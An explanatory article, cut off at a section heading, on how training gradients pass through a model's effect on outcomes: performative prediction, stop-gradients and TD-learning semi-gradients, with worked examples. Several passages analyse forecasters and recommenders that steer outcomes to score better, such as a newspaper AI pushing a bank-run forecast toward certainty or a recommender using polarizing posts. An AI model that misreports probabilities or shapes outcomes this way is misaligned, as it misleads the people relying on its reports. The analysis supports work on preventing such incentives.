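# Training gradients that pass through a model's effect on the world: differentiable simulators, learned world models and stop-gradients

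## Losses, gradients and predictions that change what they predict

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training searches for parameter values that make the model's outputs good by some measure, which usually compares each output with an answer recorded beforehand. For neural networks, the search nearly always follows gradients, which show the direction in which to adjust each parameter. Some training programs also include a model of what happens after the output, such as a physics simulator or a formula for how customers react to a price. The gradient can then pass through that simulator or formula, so that training rewards the model for changing the outcome as well as for matching it. This is the purpose of the method in robotics, but it may be unintended in a forecaster or recommender system.

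### Loss, gradient and backpropagation

A *loss* is a number that measures how bad an output is. Suppose a bank's model forecasts whether a loan applicant will default by multiplying the applicant's debt ratio x by a single parameter w. The loss is the squared error (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the applicant defaulted and 0 if they repaid. For a defaulter with x = 0.5, w = 0.4 gives a forecast of 0.2 and a loss of 0.64.

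The *gradient* is the list of derivatives of the loss, one for each parameter. Each derivative is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient and subtracts a small multiple of it from the parameters. According to Blondel and Roulet (2024), in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, methods that only evaluate the loss at trial points can handle perhaps ten parameters, while methods that use derivatives scale to billions.

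To get the derivatives, the software treats the program as a *computation graph*, a network of elementary operations in which each passes its result to the next. *Backpropagation* goes through this graph in a forward pass and a backward pass (*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, 2025). The forward pass computes the values, here the forecast of 0.2 and the loss of 0.64. The backward pass starts at the loss and multiplies derivatives link by link, using the chain rule. The loss changes by 2(p − y) = −1.6 per unit of forecast, and the forecast changes by x = 0.5 per unit of w, so the loss changes by −0.8 per unit of w. With a step size of 0.1, w rises to 0.48, the forecast rises to 0.24, and the loss drops to about 0.58. The procedure is the same in a large network, but with many more links. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) presented it for neural networks in *Learning representations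 by back-propagating errors*. In their description, it shrinks the difference between a network's actual output and a fixed desired output.

The chain rule can multiply only the links that the program contains. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, records the operations of the forward pass on a "tape" and runs through the tape in reverse to compute gradients. TensorFlow's *Introduction to gradients and automatic differentiation* lists ways a link can go missing. If one step of the calculation happens outside the library, even an ordinary average in another Python package, the gradient comes back as "None". Integers and text also break the chain, as does stored state, because the tape holds a variable's current value and not the history that led to it. With an if-statement, the gradient follows only the branch the program took and doesn't account for how a different input would have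 changed the choice.

The bank's forecast may well affect whether an applicant defaults, because it influences the interest rate the bank charges. The automatic differentiation tape doesn't record this effect. The default is added to a database years later and enters training as a constant, so no derivative connects it to the forecast, and gradient descent proceeds as though the effect were zero. Even copying the bank's pricing rule into the training code might not help, since a rule like "above 0.3, charge 12 percent" is a branch, and automatic differentiation doesn't differentiate through the branch condition.

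### What training on fixed labels assumes

The recorded defaults are *fixed labels*, meaning targets that were settled before the model produced its output and that the output cannot change. In the standard theory of supervised learning, every example z, made up of an applicant's features and the outcome, comes from some probability distribution D. The goal is to find the parameters θ with the lowest *risk*, which is the expected loss over examples drawn from D. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction* that this assumes predictions cannot alter the source of the data.

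The traditional assumption that the data distribution does not depend on the model's parameters also simplifies training. Blondel and Roulet show that, under this assumption and mild conditions, the gradient of the average loss is the average of the gradients for individual examples, so a program can draw some examples, backpropagate on each and take the mean. If the parameters affect which examples are drawn, this method leaves out part of the gradient.

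The assumption holds for old loan files, because a new model can't change whether a past borrower repaid. It fails when the bank starts using the forecasts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this happens. In the first, customers with a high forecast risk of default may get a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely, so the model turns out to have underestimated their risk. The bank could perhaps fix this by making its forecasts conditional on the rate. In the second, which is harder to fix, applicants learn what the model responds to and adjust their finances, for instance by changing their payment patterns, so the correlations in the old files stop holding. *Performative Prediction made practical* (ICLR Blogposts) gives an example in which the model does well for its first weeks and declines some months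 later, when rejected applicants return with adjusted profiles.

Economists recognized this difficulty long before machine learning researchers did. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an economic forecast published with authority would change the activity it described and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and independently Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true. Suppose the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. The graph of outcome against forecast is then an unbroken curve from the left edge of a square to the right, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere. At that point, called a *fixed point*, the forecast equals the outcome it brings about.

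Acting on a prediction can make it more or less likely to come true. A site that predicts a visitor will like a video, and so displays it prominently, makes a click more likely. If a navigation service predicts that a road will be empty and sends drivers there, the road fills up. People sometimes make a forecast in order to change the outcome. Kehrenberg and colleagues cite American school districts that estimate each pupil's chance of graduating so that schools can help those with low chances. If the help works, pupils who were predicted to fail will graduate, and the forecasts will look wrong.

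### The map from parameters to data

Performative prediction, a field that dates from 2020, accounts for predictions that change what they predict by replacing the single data distribution D with a *distribution map* D(θ). For each setting of the parameters θ, D(θ) is the distribution of data that would result from deploying the model with those parameters. Fixed labels are the special case in which D(θ) is the same for every θ.

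The basic map has no memory, so deploying the same model yields the same data whatever the bank deployed before. This is a strong simplification for borrowers with long credit histories. The map also takes the model's parameters as input, although customers never see them. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) define the map on the model's predictions instead, arguing that predictions are what matter once a model is in use.

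The *performative risk* of a model is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment brings about:

PR(θ) = the expected value of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ).

Here ℓ is the loss. The parameters now appear in both the loss and the distribution, so the gradient has a direct term and an influence term. A programmer can delete the influence term with an instruction called a stop-gradient.

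In *Introduction to Performative Prediction*, Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic (2024) work through a small case that fits the bank if we assume a very high default rate. Applicants come in equal numbers from two groups, and half of each group default when the forecasts are neutral. The model has one parameter, θ, and forecasts a default probability of 0.5 + θ for group A and 0.5 − θ for group B. The forecasts are partly self-fulfilling, so the true probabilities become 0.5 + εθ and 0.5 − εθ, where ε is the strength of the effect. With squared error as the loss, the performative risk is 0.25 + (1 − 2ε)θ².

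As long as ε is below one half, the neutral model with θ = 0 is the best the bank can do. Above one half the sign flips, and the bank's forecasts score better the further apart it drives the groups. With ε = 0.7, the neutral model has a performative risk of 0.25. At θ = 0.5 the bank forecasts certain default for everyone in A and certain repayment for everyone in B. Then 85 percent of A and 15 percent of B default, and the risk falls to 0.15. The total number of defaults is the same as before, and the risk falls only because it has become easier to predict who will default.

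On the defaults that occurred under neutral forecasts, this model's risk is 0.5, twice that of the neutral model, so a test on past data would favour the neutral model. This model's whole advantage comes from the shift in the data after deployment. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk into a model's risk on current data and the change in that risk once the data have moved. They call lowering the current risk *learning* and moving the data somewhere more favourable *steering*.

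### Incentive, training pressure and learned behaviour

A bank with ε = 0.7 will not necessarily end up with a model that steers. There is an *incentive* to steer when some behaviour that steers would score better than the behaviour that does not. Here the arithmetic determines whether there is one, whatever training method the bank uses. There is *training pressure* to steer when the updates move the parameters toward steering. *Learned behaviour* is what the finished model does.

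Suppose the bank retrains in the ordinary way, by deploying a model, collecting the resulting defaults, fitting a new model to them and deploying that. When the old parameter is θ, group A defaults at a rate of 0.5 + 0.7θ, so the best-fitting new parameter is 0.7θ. Starting from 0.5, the parameter falls to 0.35, then 0.245, and approaches zero, while the performative risk rises from 0.15 to 0.20, then 0.23, and approaches 0.25. Each round fits the current data as well as possible but raises the loss on the next data. Steering the outcomes would lower the performative risk, but retraining moves the parameter toward less steering. This happens because updating the parameters doesn't change the data, so the labels are constant while the optimizer runs. Only deployment shifts the data, a distinction that Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues make central in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative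 Prediction*.

If a programmer writes the rule for the groups' default rates into the training code, training can minimize the performative risk itself. Such a rule is a *response model*, a function that describes how people or data change in reaction to an output. The derivative of the performative risk is −0.8θ, so a gradient step of size 0.1 multiplies θ by 1.08, moving it away from zero. If θ starts at 0.01, the model reaches the extreme forecasts in about fifty steps. But after ten steps θ is only about 0.02 and the forecasts are 0.52 and 0.48, which an auditor could hardly distinguish from neutral. If θ starts at exactly zero, it never changes, because the gradient there is zero. The training objective can therefore favour steering without this showing in the behaviour of a model whose training stopped early.

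Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) found a similar gap between the best-scoring forecast and the one training produces. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, they studied scoring rules that reward honesty when a forecast cannot affect the event. They proved that when it can, the forecast with the best expected score is, under fairly mild conditions, almost never a fixed point, meaning a forecast that matches the outcome distribution it brings about. In their simulations, errors above 5 to 10 percent were common. But under the same scoring rules, repeated gradient descent that treats the current outcome distribution as given at each step leads to fixed points or close to them, so a forecaster trained this way would end up roughly accurate.

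Much of the formal work on incentives concerns the best-scoring behaviour. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) define incentives through optimal policies. A *policy* is the function that maps what a system observes to what it does, and in the cases of interest here it has trainable parameters. One of their examples is a recommender that chooses posts to maximize clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so an optimal policy may use polarizing posts to make the user click more predictably. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020) acknowledges that such analysis predicts behaviour imperfectly, because it assumes an agent "smart enough" to do whatever helps it reach its goals. The training method matters too. According to *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021), the causal structure that a learning algorithm optimizes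 may differ from the one that generates the data. For example, the bank's forecast affects whether a borrower defaults, but its ordinary training program has no causal arrow from forecast to default.

Other programs do contain the links that the bank's program lacked, from the output through its consequences to the loss. When a policy runs for several steps, the resulting sequence of states and actions is a *rollout*, which can take place in the world, in a simulator or in a *world model*. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a world model as a learned system that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. If every step of a rollout in a simulator or world model is differentiable and recorded on the tape, all of these links are in place. Even without them, methods that try varied outputs and reinforce whatever scored well can exert pressure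 to influence outcomes, and a change of training method can reveal an incentive that had stayed hidden. When does a training pipeline turn an incentive to influence outcomes into pressure to do so?

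## The direct and influence terms of the gradient, and what stopping one does

An incentive to influence outcomes shapes a model when training updates follow a gradient that includes the influence term, the part that comes from the output's effect on the outcome. A forecaster with one adjustable number can show what the direct and influence terms each do.

### Splitting the gradient

Suppose a website publishes a forecast p of the probability that a concert will sell out. A higher forecast prompts more people to buy early, so the concert sells out with probability f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p. The website adjusts p by gradient descent over many similar concerts. Its loss is the squared error (p − y)², where y is 1 for a sell-out and 0 otherwise.

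Write q for the true probability of a sell-out. The expected loss is

L(p, q) = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q.

Since q = f(p), the forecast affects the loss both directly and through q, and the full derivative is

dL/dp = 2(p − q) + (1 − 2p) · f′(p).

The *direct term*, 2(p − q), comes from changing the forecast while holding the probability fixed. It is zero when the forecast is accurate, and otherwise it moves the forecast toward q. The *influence term*, (1 − 2p) · f′(p), is the rate at which the loss changes with the probability, multiplied by the rate at which the probability changes with the forecast. When the forecast is above one half, this term is negative here, so under gradient descent it pushes the forecast up, which makes sell-outs more likely. When the forecast is below one half, the term pushes it down, which makes sell-outs less likely.

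| Forecast p | True probability f(p) | Direct term | Influence term | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | −0.08 | 0.240 |
| 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.12 | −0.16 | 0.234 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.24 | −0.24 | 0.232 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.36 | −0.32 | 0.234 |

At 0.6 the forecast is accurate and the direct term is zero, but the influence term is −0.08, so training on the full gradient raises the forecast until it reaches 0.8, where the two terms cancel. The website then reports 80 percent for concerts that sell out 68 percent of the time, and its expected loss is lower than at 0.6.

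The expected loss also equals q(1 − q) + (p − q)², the unpredictability of the event plus the squared error of the forecast. Moving the true probability from 0.60 to 0.68 makes sell-outs more predictable, which lowers the first term by 0.0224, while the squared error adds only 0.0144.

The same split holds for any model. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, write the performative risk with two copies of the parameters, one that makes the predictions and one that determines the data. The direct term is the derivative with respect to the first copy, and the influence term is the derivative with respect to the second. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) calls them the standard risk gradient and the indirect effect through the distribution shift. A developer can estimate the direct term by averaging gradients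 over the data that arrives after deployment. The influence term is harder to estimate because it requires the derivative of the distribution map, which the developer usually doesn't know and has to model or infer from experiments.

When a response model is available, the influence term becomes a path through each data point. In *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025), a function φ turns a person's original data z₀ into the data z = φ(z₀, θ) that appear after deployment. The gradient for that person is

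∂ℓ/∂θ + (∂ℓ/∂z)(∂φ/∂θ).

If φ is differentiable code inside the training program, backpropagation computes the whole sum by default.

### The stop-gradient

A *stop-gradient* is an instruction that passes a value forward unchanged but treats it as a constant in the backward pass. It is called stop_gradient in TensorFlow and detach in PyTorch, another machine-learning library. Oesterheld and colleagues write it as ⊥, so that ⊥x has the value of x and a derivative of zero. As they point out, no mathematical function has both properties, so ⊥ is notation for what the software does.

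If the website has written f into its training program, it can replace f(p) with ⊥f(p) in the loss. The forward pass still computes a probability of 0.68 for a forecast of 0.8, but the backward pass treats 0.68 as a constant and returns only the direct term, 0.24. With a step size of 0.25, the forecast falls from 0.8 to 0.74, then 0.698, and approaches 0.6. With the full gradient and the same step size, a forecast that starts at 0.6 rises to 0.62, then 0.638, and approaches 0.8.

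Many programs drop the influence term even without this instruction, because real outcomes enter them as constants, like the bank's defaults. The derivative of the squared error for one concert is 2(p − y). Its average over concerts that sell out with probability f(p) is 2(p − f(p)), which is the direct term.

Oesterheld and colleagues describe the difference as whether the gradient is inside or outside the expectation. With the same loss function and the same concerts, a program that differentiates the loss on each outcome and then averages gets only the direct term. A program that averages first has the expected loss 0.2p² − 0.32p + 0.36, which already includes the effect of p on the probabilities, so differentiating it gives both terms.

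### Stable and optimal forecasts

*Performative Prediction* by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), the paper that founded the field, names each end point. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, with those data held fixed. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. For the website, 0.6 is stable and 0.8 is optimal.

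Kehrenberg and colleagues note that stability is much easier to check than optimality. To check stability, the developer deploys the model, collects the resulting data and tests whether retraining on it would change the model. To confirm that a model is optimal, the developer would have to know how every other model would perform on the data its own deployment would produce.

For probability forecasts, stability amounts to accuracy. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if only the true probability earns the best expected score when the forecast can't affect the event. Squared error and the logarithmic loss used to train language models are both strictly proper. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that under any such rule the performatively stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points, where the forecast p equals f(p), the event's probability given that forecast. If p equals f(p), no other report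 scores better against f(p), so p is stable. If p is the best report against f(p), it must equal f(p) because the rule is strictly proper. The result requires that the forecaster can report any probability. A credit model with a few parameters can be stable and still inaccurate, because even the best fit within its class may be poor.

They also express the difference between stable and optimal forecasts as a game. One player, the forecaster, chooses the forecast p, and the other chooses q and tries to match f(p). If both players move at the same time, the forecaster takes q as given, and the only equilibria are fixed points. If the forecaster moves first and knows how the other player will respond, its best move is the performatively optimal forecast.

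### How inaccurate the best-scoring forecast is

Setting the full derivative to zero gives the size of the error under squared loss:

p − f(p) = f′(p) · (p − ½).

The error is the strength of the influence multiplied by the forecast's distance from one half. For the website, that is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Logarithmic loss makes the error smaller but doesn't remove it. The best-scoring forecast is then about 0.73, while the true probability is about 0.65.

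Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations to see how large such errors get. For events with two outcomes, they used linear response functions with slopes between 0 and 1, a family that includes the website's. Under squared error, the largest error was half the slope for slopes up to 0.5. For steeper slopes, the largest error shrank, partly because f(p) gets closer to p and partly because a forecast can't go above 1.

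They then simulated forecasts over five outcomes. For each run they drew five random probability distributions and made the true distribution an average of the five, weighted by the forecast. They stopped 52 of the 1,000 runs because they took longer than two minutes. In the other 948, the average Euclidean distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true distribution was 0.100, and the middle half of the runs fell between 0.042 and 0.138. The website's error on the same scale is 0.17. The error was only weakly correlated with the strength of the influence (0.31). It was somewhat more closely related to the position of the fixed point, and tended to be larger when the fixed point was far from an even spread over the five outcomes.

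These are toy models, and they give the forecaster a lot of power. Forecasting one outcome with certainty selects one of the five distributions outright. A single published forecast would probably have much less effect on most events. The simulations therefore show that large errors are possible, but give little evidence of how large errors are in practice.

With two outcomes and a known limit on the slope of f, some strictly proper scoring rule can in principle bring the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as the designer likes. But any such rule has to penalize mistakes far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, and the ratio grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. Oesterheld and colleagues remark that a human expert might have millions of dollars at stake near a probability of two thirds and a few cents near one half. They also proved that with three or more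 outcomes, no proper scoring rule can push the error below a certain level, which grows with the strength of the influence. Changing how the gradient is computed avoids these limits, because the direct term is already zero at an accurate forecast.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues analysed two ways to reach a stable model without a response model. In *repeated risk minimization*, which is the bank's ordinary retraining, the developer fits the model fully to the new data before each deployment. In *repeated gradient descent*, the developer takes a single gradient step between deployments. Both methods treat the current data as fixed, so they leave out the influence term.

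Starting from 0.8, repeated risk minimization moves the website's forecast to 0.68, then 0.632, then 0.613. The distance from 0.6 shrinks by a factor of 0.4 each round, which is the slope of f. For models with many parameters, the condition for convergence depends on three numbers:

- ε, the *sensitivity*, limits how far the data move. If the parameters change by a distance d, the data distribution changes by at most εd. The measure is the earth mover's distance, which counts how much probability has to shift and how far.
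- β limits how quickly the gradient of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change.
- γ is the least curvature of the loss as a function of the parameters. If γ is above zero, the loss is *strongly convex*, meaning bowl-shaped with one lowest point.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that each round of repeated risk minimization multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. Retraining therefore converges to a single stable model whenever

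ε < γ/β.

For the website, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.4, so the guaranteed factor is 0.4, as observed. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues later proved that γ/β is also the exact limit for repeated gradient descent: beyond it, there are cases where no choice of step sizes works. Below the limit, they showed that even a developer who updates and redeploys after every observation reaches the stable point, at the usual rate for stochastic gradient descent. These guarantees don't carry over directly to neural networks, whose loss is generally not strongly convex in their parameters.

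If the condition fails, retraining can go on forever. Perdomo and colleagues give a case in which the outcome is always 0 if the forecast is at least one half and always 1 if it is lower. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0, and no stable forecast exists. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a forecaster can handle such jumps in the outcome by randomizing. If it tosses a coin to choose between 0.49 and 0.50, its average forecast is 0.495 and the event happens half the time. He also proves that a learning algorithm can always find forecasts that pass a chosen set of accuracy tests of this kind, however the forecasts affect the outcome, and that it often needs no more data than ordinary supervised learning.

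For a single probability, the condition on gradient steps is looser. Treutlein and Hudson proved that small repeated gradient steps converge to a fixed point from nearby starting points if the slope of f there is below 1, so any negative slope is allowed. Repeated risk minimization needs a slope between −1 and 1. Suppose the fixed point is 0.5 and each extra point of the forecast p lowers the true probability f(p) by 1.2 points. Starting from 0.6, repeated risk minimization goes to 0.38, then to 0.644, and moves further from 0.5 each time. A gradient step that covers half the distance from p to f(p) goes to 0.49, then to 0.501, and converges to 0.5.

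A stable model can perform poorly. Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable and optimal models lie within a distance proportional to ε of each other if the loss is strongly convex and there is a limit on how fast it changes with the data. Without strong convexity, they can be far apart. For example, Izzo and colleagues use the loss zθ, where the average of z is a₁θ + a₀ and θ lies between −1 and 1. With a₁ = 2 and a₀ = 1, the optimal θ is −0.25, but repeated gradient descent settles at −0.5 and repeated risk minimization jumps between −1 and 1.

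### Which fixed point training reaches

The concert example has one fixed point, so only one forecast is accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example with three. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly based on that forecast. The forecast is accurate at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The slope of f is 0.4 at 0.1, about 1.2 at 0.6 and 0.64 at 0.9, so small stopped-gradient steps move away from 0.6 and settle at 0.1 or 0.9. A model that starts at 0.55 ends at 0.1, and the bank probably survives, while a model that starts at 0.65 ends at 0.9, and the bank probably fails.

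With the full gradient under squared error, the forecast that starts at 0.55 instead rises to 1, and the run then happens with a probability of about 0.95. A forecast of 1 has the lowest possible performative risk, 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an accurate forecast of 0.1. Its risk is lower because the loss measures only how well the forecast matches the outcome, and a near-certain bank run is easy to predict.

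Stopping the gradient removes the pressure to choose among outcomes, but not the model's influence on them, since readers still react to whatever the newspaper publishes. Which fixed point the model reaches depends on arbitrary details of training, such as the starting value, the step size and the order of the data. Treutlein and Hudson consider stopping the gradient safer than full-gradient training for a system meant only to answer questions, because its reports are accurate enough to base decisions on and nothing selects the outcome to serve a goal that people don't share. They add that the search for a fixed point could itself lead to a bad outcome, and that the safest forecasts are about things the system can't affect.

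Perdomo proved that a forecaster can match the true probabilities in every case and still have the highest performative risk of any forecaster under comparison. The simplest illustration is an event whose probability always equals the forecast, so f(p) = p. Every forecast is then a fixed point, and the direct term is zero everywhere. If the model starts at 0.5, stopped-gradient training leaves it there, and its forecasts are perfectly accurate but no more informative than a coin toss. Training with the full gradient moves the forecast to 1 if it starts at 0.51 and to 0 if it starts at 0.49. Neither kind of training depends on whether it would be better for the event to happen.

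Treutlein and Hudson suggest that a model trained only on historical data might learn to match its forecasts to its picture of the world without learning to choose outcomes, since choosing outcomes would never have improved its score. But they acknowledge that, on new questions, a learned model may pursue a different objective from the one training rewarded.

### Training set-ups compared

Whether training includes the influence term depends on how the program uses the outcome, even if the loss is always squared error. Sampled-score methods include the term without needing a derivative of f. A program that tries forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8 on enough concerts will measure average losses of 0.240 and 0.232, and will shift toward 0.8. A *learned score function*, which predicts the score of each possible forecast from past trials, has the same effect if the program picks the forecast with the best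 predicted score. Oesterheld and colleagues also warn that a search over training settings can bring the influence term back by selecting the settings that scored best after deployment.

| Training set-up | How the outcome enters training | Influence term included? | Where the concert forecast ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed labels | As old records that the forecast cannot change | No | The sell-out rate in the records |
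| Retraining on fresh data | As data from the last deployment, held fixed during each fit | No | 0.6 |
| Online gradient steps | As one new outcome per step, treated as a constant | No | Close to 0.6 |
| Sampled-score policy gradients | As the score that each trial forecast earned | Yes | Close to 0.8 |
| Learned score functions | As a prediction of the score each forecast would earn | Yes, when the program picks the best-scoring forecast | Close to 0.8 |
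| Pathwise gradients | As a differentiable function of the forecast | Yes, unless a stop-gradient blocks the path | 0.8, or 0.6 with a stop-gradient |

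## Temporal-difference learning: whether the gradient reaches the learner's own target

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the training target often contains the model's own output, whereas in the concert example it came from outside the model. The programmer must then decide whether the gradient should pass through the target, and usually chooses to stop the gradient there.

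### Training a prediction toward the next prediction

The *value* of a state is the expected total reward from following a policy from that state onward. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is a *discount factor* between 0 and 1. One way to learn values is to run the policy to the end, add up the discounted rewards and use the total as a label. These labels are unbiased but noisy, and they are available only after the run ends.

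*Temporal-difference (TD) learning*, which Sutton presented in 1988, trains each prediction toward the one that follows it. Sutton's example is a weather forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecast is 50 percent on Monday and 75 percent on Tuesday, TD learning raises the forecast for days like that Monday without waiting for Saturday. *Bootstrapping* means training a model toward a target that includes another of its own predictions.

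Write V(s) for the model's estimate of the value of state s, and w for the model's parameters. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the target is r + γV(s′). The *TD error* is the gap between target and estimate:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

If the loss is δ²/2, the parameters enter it twice, through V(s) and through V(s′). With step size α, there are two obvious updates:

- Semi-gradient: w ← w + αδ∇V(s)
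- Residual gradient: w ← w + αδ(∇V(s) − γ∇V(s′))

Standard TD learning uses the *semi-gradient*, which amounts to a stop-gradient on the target. *Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) proposed the *residual gradient*, which differentiates the target too.

Suppose the model is a table with a separate number for each state, and V(s) = 0.2, V(s′) = 0.6, r = 0 and γ = 1. The TD error is 0.4. With a step size of 0.1, the semi-gradient raises V(s) to 0.24 and leaves V(s′) alone. The residual gradient also raises V(s) to 0.24 but lowers V(s′) to 0.56. Lowering V(s′) is questionable, since the later estimate is closer to the actual rewards and usually deserves more trust.

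### The A-split example

A small textbook problem called the A-split illustrates the result. Every episode starts in state A and moves to B or C with equal chance, for no reward. The episode then ends with a reward of 1 from B or 0 from C. There is no discounting, and the model is again a table, so it can represent any set of values.

| State | True value | Semi-gradient | Residual gradient, one sample per step |
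|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The residual gradient gets B and C wrong even with unlimited data, because the true values do not minimize the squared TD error. At the true values, the step out of A has an error of +0.5 or −0.5, which adds 0.25 to the episode's squared error, and the last step adds nothing. With B at 0.75 and C at 0.25, both steps have errors of magnitude 0.25, and their squares sum to only 0.125. The loss penalizes any jump between successive estimates, including the jump that accurate estimates must make when the episode reaches B or C. The residual gradient reduces that jump by moving the later estimates toward the earlier one.

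The *Bellman error* of a state is its TD error averaged over everything that could happen next. It is zero in every state when the values are right. In *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization*, Kang and Jang (2025) give the expected squared TD error as the squared Bellman error plus γ² times the variance of the next state's estimated value. In the A-split, that variance is 0.25 at the true values and 0.0625 at the residual-gradient solution.

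Like the full gradient in the concert example, the residual gradient reduces accuracy to increase predictability. Training with it leaves errors at B and C because those errors make the model's own next estimate more predictable.

### Two samples of the next state

*Bellman residual minimization* methods minimize the squared Bellman error, which omits the variance. The gradient of this squared error in a state is the average TD error multiplied by the average of γ∇V(s′) − ∇V(s). Estimating this product without bias requires two independent draws of the next state, one for each average, which is known as the *double-sampling problem*.

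At the true values of the A-split, a move to B gives an error of +0.5 and a move to C gives an error of −0.5. With a single draw of the next state, the residual gradient always applies the +0.5 error to B, which lowers B's value, and the −0.5 error to C, which raises C's value. If the program independently draws a second next state, each error falls on B and C equally often, so the changes to each value cancel on average and the true values stay the same.

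A simulator can go back to A and toss the coin again, but a real system can't. In a deterministic environment the two draws would be the same, so one is enough. For cases where the next state is random and can't be drawn again, Kang and Jang describe training a second model to predict the average value of the next state. The program uses this model to estimate the variance of that value and subtracts it from the loss. In the A-split, the second model would learn 0.5 for state A, the program would subtract 0.25, and the true values would again have a loss of zero. The correction is exact only if the second model can represent the averages.

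Minimizing the Bellman error can distort the values even without sampling bias. Suppose the starting state that the model observes as A is really two hidden states, one that always leads to B and one that always leads to C. Every step is deterministic, so a single sample gives the correct gradient. But the values that minimize the Bellman error are 0.5 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C, because each hidden state has a real error and no single estimate for A can fit both. The recorded data are indistinguishable from data generated by the original A-split, where the minimum lies at the true values, so no amount of such data can determine which values minimize the Bellman error. Zhang, Boehmer and Whiteson (2020), in *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning*, list this among the main objections to Bellman residual minimization.

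### When the semi-gradient diverges

The argument for differentiating the target is that the semi-gradient can fail altogether. Suppose a single parameter w sets the value estimates of two states, w for the first and 2w for the second. The first state leads to the second and every reward is 0, so the correct w is 0. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9 and the step size 0.1.

If w starts at 10, the first state's estimate is 10 and its target is 18. A semi-gradient update raises w to 10.8, which raises the target to 19.44. Each update multiplies w by 1.08, so w is about 22,000 after a hundred updates. The residual gradient also includes the target's dependence on w. Since raising w raises the target faster than the estimate, the residual gradient update lowers w instead. Each update multiplies w by 0.936, so w approaches 0.

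The target here is 1.8w, so its slope is 1.8, which fails the earlier condition that the slope be below 1 for small stopped-gradient steps to settle. Many programs use a *target network*, a copy of the value model that supplies the targets and is refreshed only occasionally. This often steadies training, but here fitting w fully to each frozen target would still multiply w by 1.8 at every refresh.

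w diverges only if training keeps revisiting the first step without also updating on what follows the second state. If the data came from the policy whose values the model is learning, every visit to the second state would be followed by another update, which would pull w back down. *Off-policy* data, which come from a different policy, may lack those updates. Training can therefore diverge when it combines off-policy data, bootstrapping and a model that shares parameters between states. Baird constructed a complete example with seven states and no rewards, in which the semi-gradient diverges at any step size.

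*Gradient-TD* methods, which date from 2009, are a third option. For a model that is linear in its parameters, one version uses the update

w ← w + α(δ∇V(s) − γe(s)∇V(s′)),

where e(s) is a second model's running prediction of the average TD error in state s. The residual gradient has δ in place of e(s). In the A-split, the average error at A is zero once the values are right, so e(A) goes to zero and the update leaves B and C alone. The method heads for the same solution as the semi-gradient, but it also converges on off-policy data. It roughly doubles the computation and adds a second step size to tune. According to Zhang and colleagues, its estimates vary so much that it has succeeded only on simple problems.

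### How the methods compare in practice

Residual gradients are usually slow because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, the model tends to represent successive states similarly, so ∇V(s) and ∇V(s′) nearly cancel. They also cite a proof that TD learning gives more accurate values, while residual gradients give values that are more consistent from one state to the next, as in the A-split.

Baird's remedy was to mix the two by multiplying the γ∇V(s′) term by a weight η between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues tested this in DDPG, a continuous-control algorithm that trains a *critic* network to estimate the value of taking an action in a state and an *actor* network to choose the action. Their version also used target networks in both directions, which gave the critic a steady reference for both the earlier and the later estimate. They ran it five times on each of 28 tasks from the DeepMind Control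 Suite and five from MuJoCo, another set of simulated robot tasks. The area under the learning curve, a measure of how fast the system learned, rose by 20 percent in the median task and 41 percent on average.

These gains came with η = 0.05, so the update was still almost entirely a semi-gradient. On the task used to choose η, every variant failed at η = 0.8 or 1, and adding the residual term to ordinary DDPG without the extra target network did not help. A version for three Atari games performed about the same as the original algorithm. The control tasks were nearly deterministic, so the method avoided the double-sampling problem.

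*Dual RL* (Sikchi, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) showed that more than a dozen methods for learning from recorded behaviour solve versions of the same optimization problem, some using the full gradient and others the semi-gradient. The paper also introduced two methods, one for imitating experts, which uses the full gradient, and one for learning from rewards, which uses the semi-gradient.

### Convergence and the amount of data

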